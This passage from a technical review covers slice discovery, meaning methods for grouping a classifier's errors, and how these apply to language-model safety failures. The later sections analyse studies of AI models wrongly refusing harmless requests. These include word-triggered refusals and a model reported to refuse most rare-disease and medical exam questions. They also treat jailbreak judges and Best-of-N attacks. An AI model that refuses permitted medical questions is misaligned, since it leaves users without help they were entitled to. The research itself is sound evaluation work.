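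A more basic limitation is that people had defined these slices beforehand, so the experiment measured how easily a program can learn to recognize a known category, not whether it can discover a new one. The researchers do not report how often Llama misjudged the toxicity of comments in each slice, so the results don't show that any of them is an error slice. Identity slices probably are error slices for many classifiers, since *"You" Is Not Toxic* found that mentions of identity groups raised false-positive rates up to 3.6-fold. But that finding, like the experiment, concerns the labeling of other people's comments, not toxic text that a language model wrote.

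The method could still save a safety team a lot of work. Once someone has noticed a pattern in a log of failures, a few hundred judgments might be enough to find the other cases, provided the pattern shows in the wording.

### Toxic comments that a classifier missed

Yu and colleagues searched for unknown slices with MCSD, their method for finding high-loss groups that are closely connected in an embedding. They applied it to 244,436 comments and a classifier based on BERT, a language model from 2018. The classifier recognized 61.2% of toxic comments overall but only 25.2% of those in the slice MCSD returned. For non-toxic comments, its accuracy was 90.9% overall and 60.8% in the slice.

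Yu and colleagues used ChatGPT to describe the toxic slice. They gave it ten comments from the slice and ten from all the toxic comments, and asked for the main difference. Its output described the comments in the slice as detailed historical and ethical discussions that criticized conservatism and defended marginalized groups. The researchers read the comments and agreed that most were positive about minority groups. They concluded that the classifier tends to label such comments non-toxic, even when they are toxic.

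The hypothesis is plausible and specific, but the evidence for it is thin. ChatGPT saw only ten comments from a slice that consisted mostly of errors, so the selection effect that can mislead people looking at images applies here too. Nobody collected other toxic comments that defend minority groups and measured how many the classifier missed. Raters may also have disagreed about whether a harshly worded defense of a minority group is toxic, in which case some of the classifier's "errors" are debatable. The dataset stores the share of raters who called each comment toxic, so it would be easy to check whether raters were more divided on this slice than on other toxic comments.

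### Nine datasets and a simple baseline

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) introduces a benchmark for slice discovery on text. Six of its nine datasets involve ordinary language tasks, such as judging grammar or sentiment, and the other three contain Jigsaw comments about gender, race or religion. The paper also introduces Edisa, a variant of Domino. Domino treats the correct label and the prediction as separate categories. Edisa instead uses the distance between the correct label and the probability the model gave it, so it can distinguish narrow misses from confident ones. For example, if a model gives a toxic comment a 30% chance of being toxic, the distance is 0.7.

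The researchers fitted each method to labeled texts and then used it to assign new, unlabeled texts to slices. They checked how many of the texts assigned to error slices had been misclassified by the model. This resembles a new-input test, except that the method selects texts by their embeddings and the model's confidence instead of by a written description. For comparison, they also selected the texts on which the model was least confident, which requires no slices. The table shows the share of selected texts that were errors, averaged over the nine datasets, for three language models trained as classifiers.

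| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edisa | 63.3% | 57.0% | 51.2% |
| Domino | 50.7% | 46.7% | 37.7% |
| Lowest confidence | 51.3% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| Random picks | 31.2% | 31.6% | 18.1% |

On average, Domino did no better than picking low-confidence texts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Domino because the methods picked different numbers of texts. With ELECTRA on pairs of questions from Quora, Edisa picked 152 texts, of which 59% (about 90) were errors, while Domino picked 3,159, of which 36% (about 1,130) were errors. The confidence baseline picked the same number of texts as Edisa, so Edisa's lead over that baseline is more meaningful than its lead over Domino.

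Edisa also had more trouble with the strongest classifier. BERT misclassified about 43% of the comments about gender, and 65% of Edisa's picks were errors. ELECTRA misclassified only about 12%, and 33% of Edisa's picks were errors, a smaller share than the 44% among low-confidence comments. When Hua and colleagues reversed the model's predictions on all of Edisa's picks, accuracy on the comments about gender rose by 9.6 percentage points for BERT and fell by 4.2 for ELECTRA. They suggest that ELECTRA made too few mistakes for Edisa to learn from, which was probably also one of Domino's difficulties with the image classifier ViT-H/14. But a shortage of errors cannot explain everything, because BERT misclassified only about 17% of the comments about religion, and 87% of Edisa's picks there were errors.

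The benchmark also includes a test with known features. For each feature, such as negation or a mention of women, Hua and colleagues mixed misclassified texts that had the feature with an equal number of random texts, and measured how well the error slices recovered the first group. On comments about gender, both methods had an F1 score of about 0.68. A method that put every comment in an error slice would score 0.67, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. Scores on the other eight datasets ranged from 0.09 to 0.45. If the mixtures were as described, this test provides little evidence that either method can isolate a feature.

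### Refining the description

*DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) focuses on describing slices of text accurately. It clusters texts by meaning, without using the classifier's errors, and keeps the clusters on which the classifier does worse than average. GPT-3.5 writes a description of each of these clusters from examples, and another language model, Mixtral, checks whether the description fits each text inside and outside the cluster. GPT-3.5 uses the results to revise the description until it fits more than 80% of the texts in the cluster and fewer than 20% of the others, or until five rounds have passed.

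DISCERN addresses two problems with image methods. It sets aside clusters whose descriptions never pass the check, whereas Domino always returns a phrase. It also ignores errors when it forms clusters, so each cluster includes the texts that the classifier got right. But clustering by meaning can scatter errors that share only a tone or a way of phrasing. A description can also fit a cluster well without identifying what caused its errors.

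Menon and Srivastava tested whether the descriptions could help repair a classifier. They had GPT-3.5 write 1,000 new training texts in the style of each classifier's weak clusters, using different kinds of guidance, and then retrained the classifier. The classifiers' three tasks were identifying what type of answer a question requires, sorting news by topic and judging the sentiment of tweets about Covid.

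| Guidance for the new texts | Questions | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new texts | 58.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Examples from the cluster | 78.0% | 80.7% | 48.1% |
| Keywords | 75.7% | 80.8% | 49.3% |
| First description | 79.0% | 81.0% | 48.6% |
| Refined description | 79.2% | 83.4% | 49.1% |

On questions, accuracy rose by 20.7 points with refined descriptions and by 19.5 points with examples alone, so most of the benefit came from having more texts like the difficult ones. The refined descriptions had a clearer advantage on news, the only one of these results that was statistically significant by itself. Menon and Srivastava measured accuracy on the same validation texts in which they had found the clusters, so the gains on new texts could be smaller.

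Refinement may matter less with better models. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, refining them raised the score by only 0.4 points on news and lowered it by 1.5 points on questions. The choice of embedding had a much larger effect. With an older embedding model, accuracy on questions after the same repair was 68.2% instead of 79.2%.

In one study, 24 people judged whether new texts belonged to a weak cluster. They were right 79.2% of the time after reading a description of the cluster and 62.5% of the time after reading examples from it. The task was not easy, because the texts from outside the cluster were similar to those inside it. The study tested whether people understood what the cluster contained but, unlike the study by Johnson and colleagues, did not test whether the classifier did worse on other inputs that fit the description.

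### Reading a spotlight

Patterns in text can be difficult for people to recognize. In an earlier study, d'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight on a classifier that labeled 20,000 Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They found it hard to see what the top reviews had in common by reading them, so they listed the words that were unusually frequent in each spotlight.

The first spotlight's most distinctive words included "que", "como" and "las". These reviews were in Spanish, and the classifier, trained only on English, consistently labeled them negative. This discovery is useful because a developer could add Spanish training data or restrict the classifier to English. The other spotlights are less convincing. The researchers described the second as long-winded reviews of novels, but its most distinctive words included "wearing", "job" and "bigger". They described the third as reviews about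 customer service. Its list contained "returned" and "problem", but also more Spanish words, so it may have mixed two failures.

The reviews with the highest individual losses were almost all mislabeled. One called a CD "a waste of money" but had a rating of four or five stars. Searching only for the reviews with the highest losses would therefore mostly have found bad labels.

Spotlight's results on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, were ambiguous. The spotlights picked out many questions about packet switching and civil disobedience, the two topics with the highest loss, although Spotlight had no information about topics. The researchers saw little other structure. They were also unsure which embedding to use, because a question-answering model produces a separate embedding, or list of numbers, for each piece of the text. They used the embedding of a special marker at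 the start, and suggested that a richer representation might have revealed more.

### From classifiers to chat models

A chat model's safety failures differ from these classification errors because the model writes a response instead of choosing a label. Hua and colleagues list text generation and GPT-style models as future work. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* uses a generative model, but only for its internal representations of comments.

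Two studies come closer to language model safety failures. The Divisi study examines prompts with safe and unsafe responses, and the abstractive red-teaming study examines queries that lead a chat model to violate its character specification. Both show that groups of prompts can be a useful way to organize such failures. Neither tests how well clustering in an embedding recovers these groups, so the evidence on that question still comes from classifiers and is indirect.

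The mathematics would need little change. If a judge decides whether each request deserves an answer and whether the model gave one, the results form a confusion matrix, with harmful answers in one cell and unnecessary refusals in another. Domino could start from that table as it does for images. It is less clear what to embed. The request alone may be enough for refusals, but two harmful responses to the same request can do different amounts of harm, which an embedding of the request can't represent. Long conversations make the choice harder.

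### Text compared with images

Yu and colleagues ran the same four methods on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and comments, so their results for images and text can be compared directly. The table shows how many percentage points the classifier's accuracy in each slice fell below its average for that class. Negative numbers mean it was more accurate in the slice than on average.

| Class | Spotlight | Domino | PlaneSpot | MCSD |
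|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: blond | 50.1 | 41.8 | 8.0 | 42.6 |
| Faces: not blond | 32.3 | 16.1 | 4.6 | 22.5 |
| X-rays: ill | 26.0 | 14.0 | 2.7 | 14.0 |
| X-rays: healthy | 26.1 | 2.6 | 21.5 | 27.7 |
| Comments: toxic | 12.6 | 5.1 | 14.9 | 36.0 |
| Comments: non-toxic | −0.1 | 3.0 | −5.6 | 30.1 |

Spotlight found the largest gap in three of the four image classes but did much worse on comments. On non-toxic comments, neither Spotlight nor PlaneSpot returned an error slice. The comments did contain groups with high error rates, since MCSD found them. The older methods may have done poorly partly because their default settings were chosen for images. Hua and colleagues, for example, had to give predictions four times their usual weight to get good results from Domino on text. However, the comparison on text used only one collection of comments and one classifier, and the researchers who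 ran it also developed MCSD.

Text also takes people longer to inspect. A person can scan twenty photographs in seconds and notice that they all show men, but twenty long comments take minutes to read and may have only an attitude in common. For this reason, Yu and colleagues used ChatGPT, and d'Eon and colleagues used word counts. These methods save time but add another step where the interpretation can go wrong.

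A program can search the words in a text almost like columns in a table. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that looks for a short list of word patterns distinguishing a classifier's errors from its correct predictions. Each pattern describes its own slice and also picks out the matching texts that the classifier got right. The method can't capture a failure that has no characteristic vocabulary.

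When a dataset has no column for a criterion, a language model can add one. *What Is Wrong with My Model* introduces SemSlicer, which uses a language model to label every text in a dataset according to any criterion the user writes. Someone could use it to check Yu and colleagues' description of their slice by finding all the toxic comments that defend minority groups, including those their classifier recognized as toxic.

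## What makes a group of failures coherent

Researchers use "coherent" for three properties of a group of errors. The members may lie close together in an embedding, they may fit one description, or the model may have failed on all of them for the same reason. *CB-SLICE* ranks slices partly by closeness, using the average cosine similarity between a slice's members and its center. Plumb and colleagues require the members to share a concept that a person can understand. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, require a shared cause.

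The collapsed lungs without a chest drain had all three properties, at least roughly. Clustering partly separated them from the others, "no chest drain" described them, and the classifier had probably missed them because it relied on drains. However, a slice can have any one of these properties without the other two.

### Vine snakes and analog clocks

Wang and colleagues examined the errors of an ordinary ImageNet classifier and found a slice that consisted mainly of vine snakes and analog clocks. Their method also identifies the training images that contributed most to a slice's errors. For this slice, the top four images showed a gong, a barometer and two odometers. The researchers noticed that all four had a clock hand, which looks a little like a snake.

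If this explanation is right, the errors share a cause. But nobody would have described the slice as one kind of picture, and an embedding based on image content would probably place snakes and clocks far apart. The explanation is also only an interpretation of four images. Retraining the classifier without such images would test it.

Suppose someone collects the same classifier's errors on objects in the top half of the picture. That description is clear, but the objects could be anything, so an embedding would scatter them. The classifier might also have missed one object because it was blurred and another because its label was wrong.

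Images can also be close without sharing a description or a cause. A vine snake among leaves resembles a garden hose among leaves, which resembles a hose on a patio, which resembles a patio with a clock on the wall. A measure based on nearest neighbors, such as manifold compactness, could give this chain a high score even though no useful phrase describes all the images in it.

### Refused medical questions

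Suppose a language model refuses 40 harmless questions about painkillers. Most text embeddings would place them close together, and "harmless questions about painkillers" describes them all. But the model may refuse some because of an alarming word, as in "Why is paracetamol lethal to cats?", and others because of their format. It might refuse to explain how ibuprofen reduces swelling but answer the same question in multiple-choice form.

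Both causes are plausible. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) replaced one ordinary word in harmless prompts with a synonym, which reduced refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points in eight models. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models simple labeling tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is. The models refused more often when the prompt left the form of the answer open.

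A team could separate the two causes by writing two new versions of each refused question, one without the alarming word and one in a different format. If the model answers only the version without the word, the word is the more likely cause. If it answers both, the word and the format may have caused the refusal only in combination. The team would have to run each version several times because a model's responses can vary.

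In the painkiller example, the questions are close and fit one description but have different causes. Other invented groups of refused medical questions have only one of the three properties:

| Refused questions | Close by topic | One useful description | One cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin as a medicine, warfarin as rat poison, rat bites, rabies vaccines | Yes, as a chain | No | No |
| Questions of fewer than eight words, from any branch of medicine | No | Yes | No |
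| Help with a video about inhalers; whether a nurse may endorse a sunscreen | No | No | Yes, one training example |

The last row adapts an example from *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026). A model trained to refuse a request for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors endorse a product may also learn to refuse the harmless parts of that request, such as "create a video" or "endorse my product". Someone who saw only the two refused medical questions would be unlikely to guess the connection.

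### Grouping errors by the training data behind them

Wang and colleagues' method, InfEmbed, looks for such connections directly. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's loss on a test example $z$ would change if one training example $z'$ were missing:

$$I(z',z) = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z) .$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss fastest. The matrix $H$ describes how the gradients change as the parameters change. The result is positive if the training example helped and negative if it did harm. The formula avoids retraining the model for every training example, which would take far too long.

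Each test example has one influence value for each training example. InfEmbed compresses these values into an influence embedding, usually of 100 numbers. The dot product of two embeddings approximates the influence of one example on the other. Ordinary clustering then groups test examples that the training data affect in similar ways.

A simplified case shows what this means. If the calculation uses only the model's last layer and leaves out $H$, the similarity of two test examples is

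$$\big[(y-p)\cdot(y'-p')\big]\,(x\cdot x') ,$$

where $y$ is the true label written as ones and zeros, $p$ holds the predicted probabilities, and $x$ is the model's internal representation of the input. Suppose a classifier gives a snake a 20% chance of being a snake and an 80% chance of being a clock. Then $y-p$ is $(0.8, -0.8)$. For another snake with probabilities of 10% and 90%, it is $(0.9, -0.9)$, and the first bracket equals 1.44. For a clock that the model mistakes for a snake with 80% confidence, the bracket is −1.28. For a snake that the model recognizes with 95% confidence, it is only 0.08.

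Errors of the same type therefore fall into the same group without a setting such as Domino's gamma. But in this simplified case, a "shared cause" is little more than the same kind of mistake on inputs that the model represents similarly. Gradients from earlier layers can add information, and Wang and colleagues included some for ImageNet.

InfEmbed does well on planted slices. On dcbench, it had higher precision-at-10 than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data and slice type. The largest gain was on rare slices in photographs, where it scored 0.65 and Domino scored 0.40. On SpotCheck, it had both the highest discovery rate (0.91) and the highest false discovery rate (0.15) of the five methods Wang and colleagues compared. These benchmarks test whether a method recovers a labeled group, so they provide only indirect evidence about causes.

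In a more direct test, a classifier had to assign each X-ray to one of five age groups. In three separate runs, the researchers added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image of one age group and left the test images unmarked. Each time, InfEmbed found a slice of errors from that age group, and about 80% of the training images most responsible for the errors carried the mark. InfEmbed traced the errors to the right images but could not show that the mark caused them, because every training image of that age group had it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to work out which feature of the training images matters.

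The evidence on text is weaker. A BERT classifier sorted 7,600 news articles into four subjects and made 475 mistakes. InfEmbed returned nine slices with very low accuracy that together held about 438 of those mistakes. One contained 45 business articles that the classifier had classified as world news, perhaps because they mentioned countries. Another contained mostly technology articles that it had classified as business, many of which may have been mislabeled in the dataset. There are only twelve ways to confuse one of four subjects with another, so the slices may largely reproduce the confusion matrix. They also leave out nearly all the articles that the classifier got right, including any business articles that mention countries.

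InfEmbed needs the training data and the model's gradients, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial language model. It also needs a loss for each failure, so for an unnecessary refusal, somebody would first have to write the response the model should have given.

### Grouping errors by the model's own concepts

CB-SLICE looks for causes inside the model. Its classifiers derive the class only from predicted concepts such as "medium size", so changing one of those predictions shows directly how much the class depends on it.

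For each misclassified image, the method switches one concept off and then on and measures how far the class probabilities move. If the model gives concept $i$ a probability of $c_i$, the concept's score is

$$T_i = (1-c_i)\,D(\hat{y}_{\text{off}}\,\|\,\hat{y}) + c_i\,D(\hat{y}_{\text{on}}\,\|\,\hat{y}) ,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the original set of class probabilities and $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much another set differs from it. In an invented example, the model gives "medium size" a probability of 0.7 and "waterbird" a probability of 0.7. Switching the concept on raises "waterbird" to 0.9, and switching it off lowers it to 0.3. The score is about 0.18. A concept that moved the probability by only one or two points would score less than 0.001.

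The method keeps the highest-scoring concepts for each class and clusters the errors by how strongly the model predicted those concepts. It also favors slices whose members share both the true and the predicted values of the concepts. The table compares it with Domino on concept-based classifiers. Its last two columns give the share of the whole returned slice that belongs to the matching true slice.

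| Dataset | Precision-at-10: CB-SLICE | Precision-at-10: Domino | Whole slice: CB-SLICE | Whole slice: Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

However, CB-SLICE had a large advantage because the concept labels included the attributes that define the true slices, such as the background in Waterbirds and hair color in CelebA. A safety team would need similar labels for wording, tone and format before it could expect comparable results.

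The digit test shows why it helps to separate failures by cause. The classifier had to add two handwritten digits. In one slice, it misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. In another, it read two ones correctly but got the sum wrong, because 90% of such pairs in training were red and these were not. Labeling both slices "wrong sums" would not show that the first calls for more varied examples of the digit 3 and the second for more pairs of ones in other colors.

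CB-SLICE does not explain why the classifier misreads a 3, whereas InfEmbed might identify the training images responsible for the error without naming the relevant feature. Two errors can result from the same training images but involve different features, or the reverse.

### Causes of real refusals

Xue and colleagues tested their account of refusals by using GPT-4o to remove the harmful content from training requests while keeping the harmless parts. A version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of the resulting requests before safety training and 71.4% after training on a mixture of harmful and ordinary requests. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests to be much less like the originals, the rate fell to 45.4%. This is good evidence that training can teach a model to associate harmless wording with refusal.

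They also found that, in another model's internal representations, refused harmless prompts were closer to these leftover requests than answered harmless prompts were. This finding is harder to interpret because the researchers took the representation at the end of the prompt, just before the response, where it may already reflect the model's decision to refuse. Refused prompts could be close together there regardless of what caused the refusals.

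An alarming word can itself lead to refusal in more than one way. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that models refused harmless requests more often after training on answers with a stock opening, even one without safety language. Refusals also depended on whether the stock wording appeared alongside particular words in the requests.

Real medical refusals show how hard it is to infer causes from outside. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, which Anthropic released in June 2026, refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions in six of eight medical test sets. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, 92.3% of the refused questions came from the basic-science stage of the exam, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones. The researchers found no pattern in the refusals on pathology images. Multiple-choice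 and free-text test sets both had many refusals, so format did not predict which sets were affected. But those sets also differed in many other ways, and only rewriting the same questions in both formats would isolate the effect of format.

The model refused 1,115 of the 1,122 rare-disease cases in RareBench. The researchers reran those 1,115 with a plainer prompt that did not describe the model as a clinical decision support system. The model answered 104 of them (9.3%), and they concluded that the framing mattered little.

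Their refusal rates by data source suggest otherwise. The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but they add up to exactly 104 answers, so they probably come from the repeat. In that case, the model answered 42 of 82 cases from one source, mostly adult autoimmune diseases, and only 2 of 624 from a source dominated by severe childhood metabolic disorders. Framing would have mattered for about half of the first group and almost none of the second, a difference that is not visible in the overall 9.3%. The model ran only once on each question with each prompt, so some of the changes could be random.

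The refusals may not have come from the language model. All of the original RareBench refusals were empty responses, which is consistent with a separate filter blocking the questions before they reached the model. If so, searching the model's training data for the cause would be a mistake. Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell from outside the system whether there was such a filter, and they state that their study measures behavior, not its cause.

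### What text embeddings group together

A search for safety failures will miss those that depend on tone, format or length if its embedding mostly reflects topic. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets that test sensitivity to style, with tasks such as judging whether two texts have the same author. Embeddings trained for meaning generally did worse than those trained for style. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the top five models on the standard benchmark for text embeddings, scored 34.7 out of 100 overall. Counting function words, such as "the" and "you", scored 36.5.

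The difference was especially large in clustering, where Qwen3 scored 2.7 and the best style embedding 25.9. Even 25.9 is low, so switching to a style embedding would only partly solve the problem. Ordinary embeddings do contain some information about form, however. A simple classifier trained to predict linguistic features from Qwen3's embeddings was 43% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing. A method that learns from labeled failures could use this information even where clustering does not.

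Telling an embedding model which property to group by may not help either. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, clustered 1,000 solutions to math problems. An ordinary embedding grouped them by subject, such as money or time. An embedding model that accepts instructions did the same, even when told to group solutions by their style of reasoning. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder and kept only the 500 features whose labels were most related to step-by-step reasoning. Clustering on those features produced groups such as solutions that use "first" and "then" and solutions that calculate without explanation.

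Selecting features this way requires someone to suspect that reasoning style matters. The list of features may also have gaps. Jiang and colleagues had labels for 61,521 of their autoencoder's 65,536 features, and they suggest that its supplier had removed many of those related to harm, which a safety team might need.

A search can also return texts about a behavior instead of examples of it. In their retrieval test, a search for "model stuck in repetitive loop" using ordinary embeddings returned a text about repetitive loops, while a search using the autoencoder's features returned a text that repeated itself. A search for manipulative prompts could similarly return harmless questions about manipulation.

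Embeddings capture more than topic. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, gave a small embedding model 8,327 passages, each with a near-copy that changed one fact and a faithful but usually much longer rewrite. In 99.58% of cases, the near-copy was closer to the original than the rewrite was. On another collection, the same model placed texts with the same content but different styles closer together than texts with different content 99.87% of the time. Broad content seems to dominate when texts are about different things, and wording and length matter more when they are about the same thing. A harmless question and a harmful one that differ by a single word could therefore be closer together than two wordings of the harmless question.

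The SpotCheck results are consistent with this. Every method struggled to find failures defined by relative position, and the defining feature affected performance more for methods that used outside embeddings. Like the position of a square, the format of a prompt may be easy to describe but only weakly represented in an embedding built for another purpose.

One advantage of text is that a language model can read a group of prompts and describe it directly, without the shared image-text space that Domino needs. But a description can fit a group very well and still miss what matters. In the math example, another language model sorted solutions using only the cluster descriptions. It placed 98% of one subject-based cluster correctly but only 55% to 75% of each style-based cluster, even though subject was the wrong property to group by. Similarly, "harmless questions about painkillers" could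 accurately describe every prompt in a group of refusals without explaining any of the refusals. More coherent image slices also did not lead people to more reliable conclusions.

### When a category needs no cause

A category can be useful even if nobody knows why its members fail. Okonkwo and colleagues suggest that users of Claude Fable 5 could avoid the affected types of question or send refused ones to another model. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, refused none of the RareBench cases, so a clinic could send it childhood metabolic cases without knowing why Fable 5 refuses them, as long as the category predicts refusals on new cases.

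This is a strong argument, especially for people who use a model but can't change it. Requiring a proven cause would rule out many useful warnings, and even with the vision methods designed to find causes, a person still has to supply part of the explanation.

The argument is weaker for repairs. Xue and colleagues compared two sets of harmless requests for use in safety training. Their Llama model refused 95.8% of a set of grade-school math problems when trained with about 22,000 general requests, but only 1.0% when trained with 248 requests based on the harmless parts of the harmful training examples. The smaller set also raised the model's rate of failing to refuse harmful requests from 1.4% to 8.0% on one test. A developer who knew only that the model refused math problems would have had no reason to choose those 248 requests.

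Predictions can also fail when circumstances change. Sex predicted the performance of the pneumothorax classifiers only while men and women had chest drains at different rates. Likewise, if 30 of the 40 painkiller refusals come from alarming words and 10 from format, "questions about painkillers" may predict refusals well today. After a developer fixes the model's response to alarming words, the category will contain mostly answered questions, and the 10 remaining refusals will have more in common with refused questions on other subjects.

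## Measuring failure rates for groups of prompts

In most of the vision tests, every image came with a correct label, the classifier gave one answer per image, and each slice could be compared with the dataset average. None of this holds for a chat model. Before saying that a model fails unusually often on a group of prompts, a team has to decide who labels the failures, how many responses to collect for each prompt, and which other prompts to compare the group with. Each choice can create an apparent error slice or hide a real one.

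### When the judge is wrong

Suppose that 1% of a model's responses are unsafe, and that a judge flags 90% of the unsafe responses and 3% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 responses, the judge flags 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and 297 of the 9,900 safe ones. About 77% of the flagged responses (297 of 387) are therefore safe, and a slice discovery method that searched them for patterns would mostly group the judge's mistakes.

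Let $\pi$ be the share of responses that are unsafe, $r$ the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of safe responses that it flags. The share of flags that are correct, called the judge's precision, is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} .$$

Precision depends heavily on $\pi$. The judge in this example has a precision of 23%, but it would have a precision of 97% on a dataset where half the responses were unsafe.

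Published precision figures can mislead because precision depends on how common unsafe responses are in the test data. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a precision of 94.4% for its judge, based on 270 responses that two experts also labeled. Roughly 72% of those responses were unsafe, and the judge wrongly flagged 10 of the 75 or so safe ones, about 13%. If it made mistakes at the same rates on data where only 1% of responses were unsafe, about 6% of its flags would be correct. Precision on ordinary conversations would probably be higher than that, because most of them are obviously harmless and easier to judge than responses to attacks.

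The values of $r$ and $f$ are easier to compare between studies because they don't directly depend on how many responses are unsafe. The table lists them for several judges, calculated from published counts and scores. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 responses. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defense for models that accept audio, checked its judge on 500.

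| Judge | Unsafe responses flagged | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* | 97% | 16% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, in the same study | 65% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, in the same study | 17% | 1% |
| Judge in *SARSteer* | 98% | 14% |
| Judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 87% | 13% |

Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision in its study, 94%, but it missed about five out of six unsafe responses.

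Newer models are not reliably better judges. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), a test on conversations with AI companions, GPT-5.4 had a false positive rate of 26%, compared with 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6% to 8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Judges also differ in which kind of error they make more: *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests them on human rights violations, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed more violations than they wrongly flagged, while ChatGPT did the reverse.

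Uneven judge errors are a bigger problem than errors spread evenly over all prompts, which would add noise but no false patterns. Suppose that 1% of responses are unsafe, both for medicines and for other subjects, but the judge wrongly flags 12% of the safe responses about medicines and only 3% of the other safe responses. It will flag 12.8% of all responses about medicines and 3.9% of the others. The medicine group will look more than three times as bad as the rest, although the model does no worse on it. This is the equivalent of a noisy-label slice in images.

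Judges seem to make more errors on some kinds of prompts than on others. The *SARSteer* judge flagged some safe responses because of surface cues about their topic, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that disagreement between judges depends on the kind of harm.

The largest of these human checks is in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). The researchers attacked four models with harmful requests. People then rated 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged, and considered 5,205 of them (78%) harmless. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The researchers also tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. These judges were right only slightly more than half the time, and their accuracy varied with the topic, the attack and the model.

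This test was unusually hard because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, but a file of suspected failures is the same kind of sample. Having several judges vote may not help much either, because on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong.

If a team knows a judge's error rates, it can correct an overall failure rate. When the judge flags a share $q$ of all responses, the true share of unsafe responses is

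$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f} .$$

In the first example, this gives $(0.0387 - 0.03)/(0.90 - 0.03)$, or 1%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops statistical tests on the same principle, combining a small set of human labels with a much larger set of judge labels. But the correction fails for a group in which the judge's error rates differ from its overall rates. For the medicine responses, using the overall rates gives a failure rate of about 11%, when the true rate is 1%. People therefore need to label a sample from each group the team plans to report. In the medicine group, only about 7% of the flags are correct, so reading even 50 flagged responses would reveal the problem.

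### One prompt, many responses

An image classifier normally gives the same answer every time for the same image. A chat model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request 49 times and answer it the fiftieth time. A failure rate therefore describes a prompt more accurately than a single pass or fail label. The failure rate $p_i$ of prompt $i$ is the share of responses that would be failures if the model answered the prompt many times under fixed settings. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ responses is $1-(1-p_i)^n$. For a prompt that fails one time in 50, the chance is 2% with one response, 10% with five, 64% with 50 and 95% with 150.

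In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured the effect on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety test set. They collected five responses to each prompt, then 150 per prompt in a separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
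| Prompts with a failure, 5 per prompt | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 per prompt | 1,554 | 290 |

The overall failure rate hardly changed, but the number of prompts that failed at least once doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. A slice discovery method that starts from a list of failed prompts would therefore search quite different lists in the two runs. The longer list adds many prompts that fail rarely, perhaps for different reasons from the frequently failing prompts that make up most of the shorter list.

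False flags also accumulate as more responses to each prompt are judged. If every Gemma response had been safe and the judge had wrongly flagged one in 3,000 at random, about 280 prompts would have had at least one flag among their 150 responses. Random errors can't explain most of the original 84 prompts, because 76 of them failed again in the second run, but they could explain many of the others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a similar effect for Best-of-N, an attack that can try thousands of variations of one request and succeeds if the judge flags any response. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack but was the least successful after correction for false flags.

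The judge may have missed failures as well. One of the researchers rated 200 responses by hand, including 100 that the judge had labeled safe and coherent, and considered 19 of those 100 to be failures. If those 100 responses were typical, which they may not have been, the judge missed far more failures than it caught, since it flagged less than 8% of Qwen's responses and less than 1% of Gemma's.

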